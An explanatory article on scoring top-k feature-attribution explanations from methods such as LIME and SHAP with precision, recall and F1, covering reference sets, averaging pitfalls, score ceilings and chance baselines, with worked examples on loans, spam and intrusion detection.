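# Precision, recall and F1 for top-k feature explanations: what the scores measure and what they do not show

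## What is a top-k feature explanation, and what do precision, recall and F1 usually measure?

A feature explanation lists the inputs that mattered most to one prediction of a machine-learning model. If a model turns down a loan application, the explanation might list the applicant's income, existing debt and late payments. Many methods produce such lists, and they often disagree about the same prediction, so researchers need a way to grade the lists. They commonly use precision, recall and F1, which engineers have long used to test classifiers and search engines.

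### How an explainer produces a list

A model here is a function that takes a set of input values, called features, and returns a prediction. In a table of patients, the features might be age, blood pressure and blood glucose. In a text they are usually words, and in an image they are often small patches. The prediction might be a class ("spam"), a probability or a quantity such as a price.

An explainer is a method that scores each feature by its importance to one prediction. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) calls such explanations local because they concern a single decision rather than the whole logic of the model. For d features, the explainer returns d scores, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes as a distribution of credit or blame for the prediction. The sign of each score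 shows whether the feature counts for or against the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has the flu, where sneezing and headache count for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

That example comes from the paper that introduced LIME, one of the two best-known explainers. LIME makes many copies of the input, each with some features switched off, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

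The other well-known explainer is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and based on a result from game theory. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the input's features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. The order usually matters, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Suppose the average output is 10 and the output for this input is 20. Revealing feature A first moves the expected output from 10 to 14, and revealing B then moves it from 14 to 20. In the opposite order, B moves it from 10 to 12, and A moves it from 12 to 20. A's contributions are 4 and 8, so its score is 6; B's are 6 and 2, so its score is 4. The scores add up to 10, the difference between the average output and the output for this input. With many features, the exact calculation takes too much computation,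 so programs estimate the scores from samples.

Few people can use several hundred feature scores. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore designed LIME to select K features before fitting their weights. With SHAP and most other explainers, the user gets a score for every feature, sorts the features by score and keeps the first k. The result is a top-k list, or E for short.

To sort features by their contributions, the user has to decide how to treat negative contributions. *Shapley Values and Additive Explanations*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an example in which a model of house prices has a baseline of 22.29 and predicts 18.25 for one neighbourhood. The table below shows the six contributions the chapter lists for that prediction and adds their ranks under two sorting rules.

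| Feature | Contribution | Rank by absolute value | Rank by signed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| rm (number of rooms) | −2.230 | 1 | 6 |
| ptratio (pupils per teacher) | −1.252 | 2 | 5 |
| indus (industrial land) | −0.431 | 3 | 4 |
| crim (crime rate) | 0.217 | 4 | 1 |
| lstat (lower-status residents) | 0.090 | 5 | 2 |
| nox (air pollution) | −0.069 | 6 | 3 |

With k = 3, sorting by absolute value gives rooms, pupils per teacher and industrial land. Sorting by signed value gives crime, lower-status residents and pollution. The lists share no features, although they come from the same explainer, model and prediction. The signed list explains this prediction poorly because the model predicted a price below the baseline, and the list omits the features that lowered it most.

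Signed sorting is sometimes useful. Ribeiro and colleagues note that someone explaining an image classifier may want to highlight only the patches that count towards a given class, because those patches suggest why the model would see that class in the picture. In other settings, sorting by absolute value is common. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explainers, prioritises the largest contributions regardless of sign because negative contributions can offset positive ones. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) takes the top k features by absolute SHAP value in one of its selection strategies, and checks separately whether the size of a score and its sign are right. If an evaluator publishes results for "the top five features" without giving the sorting rule, readers can't tell which list the results describe.

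### Precision, recall and F1 for a classifier

Precision, recall and F1 usually measure how well a classifier picks out the members of one class, called the positive class. For example, a spam filter checks 100 emails, 10 of which are spam. It marks 12 emails as spam and is right about 8 of them.

| | Actually spam | Actually not spam |
|---|---|---|
| Filter marks it as spam | 8 true positives (TP) | 4 false positives (FP) |
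| Filter leaves it in the inbox | 2 false negatives (FN) | 86 true negatives (TN) |

Precision is the share of the marked emails that really are spam:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 8 / 12 ≈ 0.67

Recall is the share of the actual spam that the filter caught:

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 8 / 10 = 0.80

Precision and recall reflect different errors, which affect the user in different ways. In Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a false positive is a legitimate email sent to the spam folder, where the recipient may never see a job offer or an invoice. A false negative is a spam email that reaches the inbox, which is usually a nuisance but can be worse if the email is a fraud. Low precision means that a large share of the emails the filter marks as spam are legitimate, while low recall means that the filter misses much of the spam.

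The filter's designer can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Most filters compute a probability that an email is spam and mark it if that probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose a higher threshold leaves 7 marked emails, 6 of them spam. Precision rises to 0.86 and recall falls to 0.60. Which setting is better depends on which error does more harm. Google advises paying attention to recall when false negatives are worse, and to precision when the positive predictions need to be right.

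F1 combines the two scores into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the original filter, that is 16 / 22, or about 0.73. F1 uses a harmonic mean so that it stays close to the lower of precision and recall when the two are far apart. A filter that marks only one email, correctly, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, even though the filter missed nine of the ten spam emails, while F1 is 0.18. A filter that marks all 100 emails has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.1 and the same F1.

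None of the three formulas includes true negatives. If we add 900 ordinary emails that the filter correctly leaves alone, precision, recall and F1 stay the same, but accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, rises from 94% to 99.4%. This is why engineers avoid accuracy when the positive class is rare. On the original 100 emails, a filter that never marked anything as spam would be 90% accurate but catch no spam. Google warns that recall also becomes less meaningful when there are only one or two actual positives; with one, recall can only be 0 or 1.

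### Precision at k in document search

A search engine returns a ranking of documents, but precision and recall are calculated on a set. The standard solution, described in Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, is to treat the first k documents as the set. Human assessors have judged which documents in the collection are relevant to the query. Precision at k is the number of relevant documents among the first k, divided by k. If 6 of the first 10 results are relevant, precision at 10 is 0.6. If the collection holds 15 relevant documents, recall at 10 is 6 / 15, or 0.4.

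If the list is extended from ten documents to eleven and the eleventh is relevant, recall rises to 7 / 15 and precision to 7 / 11. If it is not relevant, recall stays at 6 / 15 and precision drops to 6 / 11. Recall therefore never falls as the list gets longer, but precision can rise or fall.

Precision at k suits web search because users care mainly about the first page of results. It also saves the evaluator from having to count the relevant documents in the whole collection, but scores for different queries are hard to compare. The Stanford NLP Group gives the example of a query with only 8 relevant documents. A perfect search engine, which ranks all 8 at the top, gets a precision at 20 of only 8 / 20 = 0.4, while a mediocre engine might get 0.5 on a query with hundreds of relevant documents. One remedy is R-precision, which sets k to the number of relevant documents, here 8, so that a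 perfect engine gets 1 on every query. Precision and recall are equal at that k because they have the same denominator.

### What might make an explanation good

A top-k feature list is also a ranking cut at k. To score it in the same way, an evaluator needs a reference set, R, in place of the assessors' judgments. R contains the features that the evaluator treats as the right answer. Precision is then the share of the list that is in R, and recall is the share of R that is in the list. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, observe that some evaluators collect references from human annotators and others infer them from a proxy. For a linear model, researchers often use the model's own coefficients as the proxy.

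Whatever its source, the reference set should relate to the qualities people want in an explanation, of which researchers distinguish several. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two that earlier authors had often treated as one. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, or how well it matches the reasons they would expect. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model did with a given input. A heatmap that highlights parts of an image the model did not use is unfaithful, even if those parts look sensible.

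An explanation can be accurate about the model without being convincing, and the reverse is also possible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. For one post, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the important words. These words are absurd as an account of how atheism differs from Christianity, but they probably described the model correctly. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the model could easily have learned the shortcut. The opposite failure is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning, and who has no reason to doubt the explanation.

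Completeness, in its everyday sense, means that an explanation includes everything the prediction depended on. A list can be faithful in what it includes but still incomplete, for example if it names three features the model used and omits a fourth that it used just as much. Specialists also use the word for a property of the scores. Sarpong and Commey define it as the requirement that all the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline, as the scores for features A and B did above. Because this requirement applies to the full set of d scores, an explainer can meet it and still produce an incomplete list when the ranking is cut at k.

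Researchers cannot read a model's reasons directly, so they often look for evidence of faithfulness by experiment. In an intervention test, they remove, keep or change features and record how the model's output responds. For the flu patient, they might delete the sneezing and the headache from the record and see whether the predicted probability of flu falls. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the two usual tests for text. To test comprehensiveness, an evaluator removes the highlighted words and checks whether the model's confidence in its prediction drops. To test sufficiency, the evaluator keeps only those words and checks whether the model still makes the same prediction. Despite its name, the comprehensiveness test does not show that the list is complete, because confidence may drop sharply even if the list omits other words that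 mattered.

Explanations need to be checked because explainers can disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explainers on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Rawal and colleagues give the example of a patient whom a neural network classifies as diabetic. SHAP gives glucose the largest positive score and body mass index a negative one, so the patient's weight appears to count against the diagnosis. Integrated Gradients, which works from the model's gradients, gives body mass index a positive score. A doctor who wants to check the prediction cannot accept both explanations at face value and has to ask whether each one is good.

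## What changes when features take the place of labels?

Suppose a bank's model uses d = 20 features and rejects a loan application. An explainer ranks the features, and an evaluator keeps the top k = 5 as the list E: late payments, income, postcode, existing debt and age of the bank account. The evaluator's reference set R has r = 4 features: late payments, income, existing debt and years in the current job. Features in both E and R are hits, so there are h = 3 hits.

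| | In the reference set | Not in the reference set |
|---|---|---|
| In the top-k list | 3 | 2 |
| Not in the top-k list | 1 | 14 |

The formulas are the classifier's, with hits in place of true positives:

feature-level precision = h / k = 3 / 5 = 0.60

feature-level recall = h / r = 3 / 4 = 0.75

feature-level F1 = 2h / (k + r) = 6 / 9 ≈ 0.67

If we swap the two sets, precision and recall change places and F1 stays the same, so the arithmetic doesn't depend on R being the truth. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) suggests a similar reading of one classification score, as a measure of agreement between two annotators, the classifier and the reference. Whether a feature-level score also measures correctness depends on why the evaluator chose R.

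### The Feature Alignment metrics

Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025), in *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, applied these formulas to intrusion detection, where a model labels each record of network traffic as harmless or as a type of attack. They call the three scores Feature Alignment Precision (FAP), Feature Alignment Recall (FAR) and Feature Alignment F1 (FAF1). For each type of attack, they listed the features a security analyst would expect to matter, based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and D3FEND, its counterpart for defenders. They used SHAP to produce the ranked lists.

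They define each score at three levels:

- At instance level, FAP, FAR and FAF1 are h / k, h / r and 2h / (k + r) for a single traffic record.
- At class level, each score is the mean of the instance scores over the test records of one attack type that the detector classified correctly.
- At dataset level, each score is the mean of the class scores over all attack types, leaving out harmless traffic. A rare attack therefore counts as much as a common one.

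Each attack type has one reference set, but SHAP produces a separate list of features for each record. If a detector flags two denial-of-service records for different reasons, SHAP may return two different lists, and the evaluator compares both with the same ten expected features.

Alquliti and colleagues describe FAP as the correctness of an explanation and FAR as its completeness. They also warn that "precision", "recall" and "F1" are interpreted differently here than usual, because their metrics assess features rather than classified instances. Other things change besides the unit of counting.

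### How the scores differ from a classifier's

A spam filter tested on 100 emails gets one precision and one recall from a single table of 100 decisions, whereas an explainer tested on 100 predictions gets a separate table for each prediction, covering its d features. These tables are small, so the scores change in large steps. With k = 5, replacing one feature in the list can change precision by 0.2. The entries in a table also depend on each other, because including postcode in a list of five leaves only four places for other features.

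The filter marks every email whose score passes a threshold, which could be none on one day and forty on the next. An explainer set to return the top five features returns five, whether the model relied on one feature or on fifteen. The evaluator therefore sets the number of positives by choosing k, which limits the scores the list can reach. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for explainers of image classifiers, sets k equal to r, as R-precision does in document search, and reports only precision. Some explainers instead determine the length by searching for a small set of features whose change would reverse the decision. *Explaining Recommendation System Using Counterfactual Textual Explanations* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayoonpour, 2023) tested four such methods on mobile phone recommendations, and the average explanation length ranged from 3 to 16 features.

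The standard of truth also changes. An email's label describes the email and does not depend on the filter. No comparable record exists of the right explanation for a prediction, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out, so someone has to construct a reference set. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features responsible for the label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction, and the reference set could contain either. In the loan example, these are the causes of default and the inputs the bank's model relies on. If the model has learned to use postcode as a shortcut, postcode counts as an error under the first standard and a hit under the second.

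A "false positive" may be a feature that the model did use. Clark and colleagues discuss suppressors, features that have no statistical relation to the class but help the model cancel out noise. For example, a background pixel may indicate how bright a photograph is, and the model can use it to correct the rest of the image. An explainer that highlights this pixel is right about the model, but the benchmark counts the pixel as an error because its reference sets contain only the shapes or artificial lesions that define the classes. Clark and colleagues do this deliberately, since users may take a highlighted pixel as a sign of the class. This choice is coherent, but it means that a perfectly faithful explanation can have a precision below 1.

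Unlike labels, features can also stand in for one another. A filter that misses one spam email does not make up for it by catching another, but two features may carry nearly the same information. Massi (2026), in *IMEX*, built a synthetic dataset of shop customers to test explainers. In this dataset, total spending and time per purchase have a correlation of 0.94. When the target is spending on promotions, the reference includes total spending but not time per purchase. A model could take much of the same information from time per purchase, and an accurate explanation of that model would then have one omission and one false positive when scored against the reference.

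Models sometimes use only some of the designed features. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on images whose designed features were objects at the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. Clark and colleagues accept that a model may use only some of the reference features and that this "must be considered equally correct", but they admit that their precision score does not fully allow for it.

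The score thus depends on the model, the explainer and the reference set. If it is low, the model may have relied on unexpected features, the explainer may have misrepresented the model, or the evaluator may have chosen the wrong reference. Alquliti and colleagues used SHAP for all three of their detectors, so differences between the detectors' scores cannot show which explainer is best. They also suggest that persistently low scores for an attack type may be a reason to revise its reference set, whereas an engineer whose spam filter has low recall would seldom start by changing the labels.

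Evaluators can remove one source of confusion by scoring explanations only for predictions the model got right. DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, cites a stricter recommendation in its catalogue of evaluation methods, which is that the model should also be sufficiently confident. Even then, evaluators are assuming that an accurate model uses the intended features.

### Empty sets and averages

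If the reference set is empty, recall is 0 / 0, which is undefined. In classification this happens only if the whole test set contains no positives, but with feature explanations it can happen for any single prediction. Alquliti and colleagues had no reference features for two attack types, infiltration and bot, and they plot the recall for both as zero. In *Robust Explainable Recommendation*, Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra (2024) took their reference features from customers' reviews and averaged only over cases that had a review. Leaving out the empty cases is better, because a zero looks like a failure of the explainer when there was nothing to find. If five attack types have a recall of 0.7 and two have empty reference sets, the mean recall is 0.7 when the empty sets are left out and 0.5 when they count as zero.

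Averaging causes a subtler problem with F1. Suppose k is 5 and there are two attack types: a port scan (a search for open entry points) with two reference features, and a denial-of-service attack with ten. The explainer finds both features of the port scan and five of the denial-of-service attack.

| | r | Hits | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port scan | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
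| Denial of service | 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Mean | | | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The mean of the two F1 scores is 0.62, but F1 calculated from the mean precision and mean recall is 0.72. Each class has one good score and one poor one, which lowers its F1. Averaging precision and recall across the classes first narrows that gap, so the second figure is higher. The mean F1 is also lower than both the mean precision and the mean recall, which readers may take for a misprint if they expect F1 to lie between them. Ranjbar and colleagues published such a case, in which one method has a precision of 0.273, a recall of 0.298 and an F1 of 0.250. The harmonic mean of the two averages would be 0.285.

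Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found both formulas in use for classifiers under the name "macro F1". They showed that the results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. The two formulas can also rank explainers differently. For the two attack types above, if explainer X finds both port-scan features but no denial-of-service features, and explainer Y finds one port-scan feature and two denial-of-service features, X has the higher mean F1 (0.286 against 0.276). Y has the higher F1 when it is calculated from the means (0.323 against 0.286).

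A published table should give the formula, and readers should check that the scores match it. Alquliti and colleagues define dataset-level FAF1 as a mean of F1 scores, but all twelve values in their results match, to within rounding, the harmonic mean of the FAP and FAR printed beside them, so they probably used that formula instead. They also note that a plain mean is sensitive to outliers, and propose medians, trimmed means or weighted means instead.

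### What a comparison of sets leaves out

Counting hits discards the order of the features, the signs of their contributions and the sizes of their scores. Users care about at least two of these. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explainers. The set of top features was the most critical information for 84% of them, which supports the practice of scoring sets. But 72% also looked carefully at the order and 76% at the signs, while 96% thought that the sizes of scores from different explainers were not directly comparable.

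Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures of agreement between two explanations of the same prediction. Feature agreement is the number of shared features divided by k, the same formula as feature-level precision. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement requires the same sign instead, and signed rank agreement requires both. The table shows two explanations of a refused loan. A plus sign means the feature counted towards refusal.

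| Position | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | late payments (+) | late payments (+) |
| 2 | income (+) | existing debt (+) |
| 3 | existing debt (+) | income (+) |
| 4 | age of account (−) | age of account (+) |

Feature agreement is 4 / 4 = 1. Rank agreement is 2 / 4, because income and debt have swapped places. Sign agreement is 3 / 4, and signed rank agreement is 1 / 4. The measures can also differ widely in practice. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words from pairs of explainers. One pair had a feature agreement of 0.61, but rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. These measures can also compare an explanation with a reference set if the reference has an order and signs, but most reference sets are plain lists of features.

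Mean rank is the average position of the reference features in the explainer's full ranking, so lower is better. It doesn't require the reference features themselves to be ranked. In the loan example, three reference features are at positions 1, 2 and 4, and the fourth, years in the current job, is outside the top five. If it is at position 6, the mean rank is 3.25; if it is last, at position 20, the mean rank is 6.75. The best possible value is 2.5. Precision, recall and F1 are the same in both cases because they don't depend on how far outside the top five a feature falls. Another remedy is to try every cutoff. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text models, computes precision and recall as the threshold moves through the word scores and reports the area under the resulting curve.

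Zhang and colleagues drop the cutoff altogether. For each feature j, let a be the explainer's score, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and let g be 1 if the feature is in the reference set and 0 if not. Then, summing over all features:

soft precision = Σ|a × g| / Σ|a|

soft recall = Σ|a × g| / Σ|g|

Suppose the five listed loan features have scores of 1.0 (late payments), 0.8 (income), 0.6 (postcode), 0.4 (existing debt) and 0.2 (age of account), and all other features have 0. The reference features account for 2.2 of the total score of 3.0, so soft precision is 0.73, up from 0.60, because the two wrong features have fairly low scores. Soft recall is 2.2 / 4 = 0.55, down from 0.75. It can reach 1 only if every reference feature has the maximum score. This requirement suited the networks of Zhang and colleagues, who built them by hand so that every reference pixel mattered equally. It suits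 a loan model less well, since debt may matter less than late payments, and an explainer that correctly gives debt a lower score loses recall.

Signed versions of these measures compare positive scores with the features that count for the prediction and negative scores with those that count against it. They can detect wrong signs, which unsigned versions cannot. For example, DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the right pixels but gave some of them positive scores and others negative ones, even when they were close together and similar in colour.

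### The same names in different fields

In research on recommender systems, the reference usually comes from the customer. *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021) extracts the aspects of a product, such as the battery or the screen, that a customer mentioned favourably in a review. Precision is the share of the explanation's aspects that the customer liked, and recall is the share of the liked aspects that the explanation included. The paper calls these scores "user-oriented" and distinguishes them from "model-oriented" tests, which change the product's aspects and check whether the system still recommends it. *Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations* (2025) makes the same distinction.

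Small choices about how to use reviews can change what the scores measure. On data from Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra could extract at most one feature from each review. Their precision, recall and F1 are therefore identical, at 0.063 for one recommender, and all three give the share of explanations that named that one feature. Ranjbar and colleagues used all the words of a review, apart from punctuation and very common words, as the reference. An earlier method, which chose from a fixed list of 88 aspects, had an F1 of 0.250 on mobile phones. Their own methods, which chose words from product descriptions, scored between 0.057 and 0.073. Ranjbar and colleagues call the comparison unfair because a word can matter to a buyer who never writes it in a review. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey, describes systems that write a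 review as their explanation, which the evaluator scores by comparing the features it mentions with those in the customer's real review.

For text classifiers, the reference is often a set of words that people marked as evidence for the right answer. DeYoung and colleagues collected seven such datasets. They state that agreement with the marked words shows plausibility but does not establish that the model relied on them. Annotators often stopped once they had marked enough words to justify the answer, so DeYoung and colleagues treat recall as only a noisy measure of completeness, except where they had asked annotators to mark all the evidence. Annotators also disagreed with each other. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, individual annotators averaged an F1 of only 0.62 against the majority's choice, so an explainer with the same score would match the majority about as well as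 a person does.

F1 also depends on whether single words or whole passages are counted. DeYoung and colleagues calculated it both ways, counting a passage as found if it overlapped enough with one that annotators had marked. On film reviews, they compared two versions of one model, only one of which had been trained on the annotators' marks. The version without this training had a higher word-level F1 (0.32 against 0.29) but a much lower passage-level F1 (0.01 against 0.12), presumably because it picked out scattered words.

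IMEX turns the importance scores into a table of ones and zeros. Massi gives a feature a 1 if its score is at least 20% above the level it would have if all features were equally important. With six features, that level is 1/6 and the threshold is 0.2. He compares this "importance table" with a table of the true connections in his synthetic data, using scores called Precision Truth, Recall Truth and F1 Score Truth. Their definitions count features, as in the loan example, but the results give a separate F1 for each feature, so the counts must be over observations. An F1 of 0 in these results is ambiguous. For spending on promotions, the rival method INVASE gets 0 for household size, which is in the reference but which it missed, and also for age, which is not in the reference and which it may have been right to leave out.

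### Are the familiar names still worth using?

These scores most closely resemble precision at k in document search. A search engine is meant to find documents relevant to the user, so an assessor who judges relevance is judging the goal itself. The goal of a feature explanation, however, is usually to describe the model. A security expert or a film fan who picks out the important features is describing the attack or the film, and the model may have used different features. The comparison with search is fairer when the explanation is meant to be relevant to a person. For example, a shop may want its explanations to mention what the customer cares about, and Alquliti and colleagues want alerts that match what analysts know about attacks. Precision and recall measure those aims fairly directly, but they are not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

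The names "precision" and "recall" are worth keeping because the arithmetic is identical, and readers who know it from classifiers will correctly expect low precision to mean many extra items and low recall to mean many missing ones. Using two scores also separates these errors, and Alquliti and colleagues criticise an earlier measure for intrusion detection because it did not separate them. New names have added confusion. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that found more than 400 metrics for explanations, and some are old formulas with new names. For example, the Importance Mass Accuracy in *EXACT* is soft precision. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) lists overlap scores called TopKIntersection and RelevanceRankAccuracy, which few newcomers would guess are related to precision.

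Adding a qualifier to the score's name is better than inventing a new name. Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra already write "feature-level precision", so readers at least know that the score counts features. "Feature-level precision at 5, against the aspects praised in reviews" also specifies the length of the list and what the features are compared with, which readers can't easily infer from "precision" alone.

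## How much of a score is fixed by k, the size of the reference set and chance?

In the loan example, three of the explainer's five features were hits. Whether three is a good result depends on how many hits were possible and how many a random list would have had on average. The evaluator can calculate both before running any explainer, from the length of the list (k = 5), the size of the reference set (r = 4) and the number of features in the data (d = 20).

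### The highest possible scores

Each hit takes up one place in the list and one feature of the reference set, so the number of hits, h, cannot exceed the smaller of k and r. Putting that maximum into the three formulas gives:

precision ≤ r / k

recall ≤ k / r

F1 ≤ 2 × min(k, r) / (k + r)

The maximum precision is below 1 only when the list is longer than the reference set, and the maximum recall is below 1 only when the list is shorter. In the loan example, precision can be at most 0.80 and F1 at most 0.89. The table shows the maximum scores for a list of five features and reference sets of different sizes.

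| Size of reference set (r) | Highest precision | Highest recall | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

These limits can give a perfect explainer a mediocre score. In the earlier intrusion-detection example, the mean F1 was only 0.62, although no list of five features could have scored higher for either attack.

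The limits can also vary within one dataset. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) tests explainers on synthetic data with 11 features. In one setting, the sign of the eleventh feature determines whether the label depends on features 1 and 2 or on features 3 to 6. Counting the eleventh feature itself, three features matter for about half of the inputs and five for the other half, so no single k gives even a perfect ranking a mean of 1 on both precision and recall. Its mean precision is 1 and its mean recall 0.8 at k = 3, compared with 0.875 and 0.9 at k = 4, and 0.8 and 1 at k = 5.

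### When the three scores are one number

For a single prediction with k = 5 and r = 4 reference features, an explainer with h hits has a precision of h / 5, a recall of h / 4 and an F1 of 2h / 9. Each score is h multiplied by a constant, so an explainer with more hits scores higher on all three, and no explainer can have higher precision but lower recall than another. F1 therefore adds no information, because there is no trade-off between precision and recall to summarize. If k = r, all three scores are h / k.

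Classifiers vary in how many positives they predict. The spam filter gained precision and lost recall when it marked fewer emails. Two explainers that must both return five features cannot trade recall for precision this way.

Precision and recall trade off again when explainers return lists of different lengths. Ellinson and colleagues compare four methods that train one network to select features and another to predict from the selection. One of them, L2X, needs the number of features in advance and uses it for every input, while INVASE, REAL-x and their own Hide&Seek choose a number for each input. For the loan application, one explainer might return two features, both in the reference set, while another returns eight, including all four reference features. The first has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and the second has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Both have an F1 of 0.67,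 so F1 doesn't show the real difference that precision and recall do.

Precision and recall can also rank explainers differently when k is fixed but r varies between predictions. In the earlier comparison, with k = 5, explainer X found both port-scan features and none of the ten denial-of-service features, while Y found one port-scan feature and two denial-of-service features. Y has the higher mean precision (0.30 against 0.20), but X has the higher mean recall (0.50 against 0.35). A hit adds 1/5 to precision in either class, but it adds 1/2 to recall for the port scan and only 1/10 for the denial-of-service attack. Mean recall therefore depends heavily on the classes with the smallest reference sets.

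### The chance level

Suppose that someone picks k of the d features at random, without looking at the model. Each place in the list has a probability of r / d of holding a reference feature, so the expected number of hits is kr / d. Dividing as before gives the chance level of each score:

precision: r / d

recall: k / d

F1: 2kr / (d(k + r))

For the loan, a random list of five features is expected to have 5 × 4 / 20 = 1 hit, which gives a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.22. The explainer had three hits. Of the 15,504 ways to choose five features from 20, 480 contain exactly three reference features and 16 contain all four, so the probability that a random list does at least as well as the explainer is 496 / 15,504, or about 0.032. The number of hits in a random list follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement.

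| Hits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for a random list | 0.282 | 0.470 | 0.217 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

About three in 100 random lists would get at least three hits. Three hits on one prediction would therefore be some evidence that a list is better than random, but not enough to establish it.

The chance level for recall depends on k but not on r, so an evaluator can raise every explanation's recall by asking for longer lists. The next table shows the scores for the loan ranking as k grows, assuming that the missing reference feature, years in the current job, ranks sixth.

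| k | Hits | Precision | Highest possible precision | Recall | Chance recall | F1 | Chance F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

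At k = 20 the list contains every feature, so any explainer, even a random one, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20. Once k exceeds r, even a perfect ranking has already listed every reference feature, so each further feature is wrong and lowers precision. If a paper reports that precision falls as k grows past r, the larger k may be the only cause.

Chance levels also differ between datasets. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, studied models that predict where certain proteins attach to DNA. Each protein prefers a short sequence called a motif, and evaluators often measure how much of the motif an explainer highlights. For 268 proteins, the overlap expected by chance ranged from 0.012 to 0.043, a 3.6-fold difference due entirely to motif length. The same raw score can therefore be further above chance for one protein than for another.

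The formula kr / d assumes that a random list is equally likely to include any feature, so it often underestimates the score expected by chance and makes the explainer look better than it is. If eight of the bank's 20 columns were the same for every applicant, almost any explainer would give them a score of zero. The list would then in effect be drawn from the other 12 features, and the number of hits expected by chance would be 1.67 instead of 1. Han and Kim found a similar effect in DNA, where motifs tend to lie near the middle of the stretch the model reads. For one protein, taking position into account raised the chance level from 0.039 to 0.070.

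For images, it is safest to measure chance directly. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), Han and Kim examined heatmaps for models that read heart ultrasounds. They generated random heatmaps and scored them in the same way as the real ones, whereas evaluators usually take the chance level to be the share of the image that the heart chamber covers. The random heatmaps scored 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose hearts take up less of the picture. Clark and colleagues also include random baselines in their image benchmarks, and report that popular explainers often struggle to beat them.

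When features enter the list together, the probability of a high number of hits can change even if the expected number does not. Suppose the 20 loan features form five groups of four that always enter the list together, and one of the groups is the reference set. A random list then consists of one whole group and one extra feature. The expected number of hits is still 1, but the probability of three or more rises from 0.032 to 0.20, because one list in five includes the whole reference set. Han and Kim make the same distinction for DNA. They use the simple formula to set the zero point of their score but not to test for significance.

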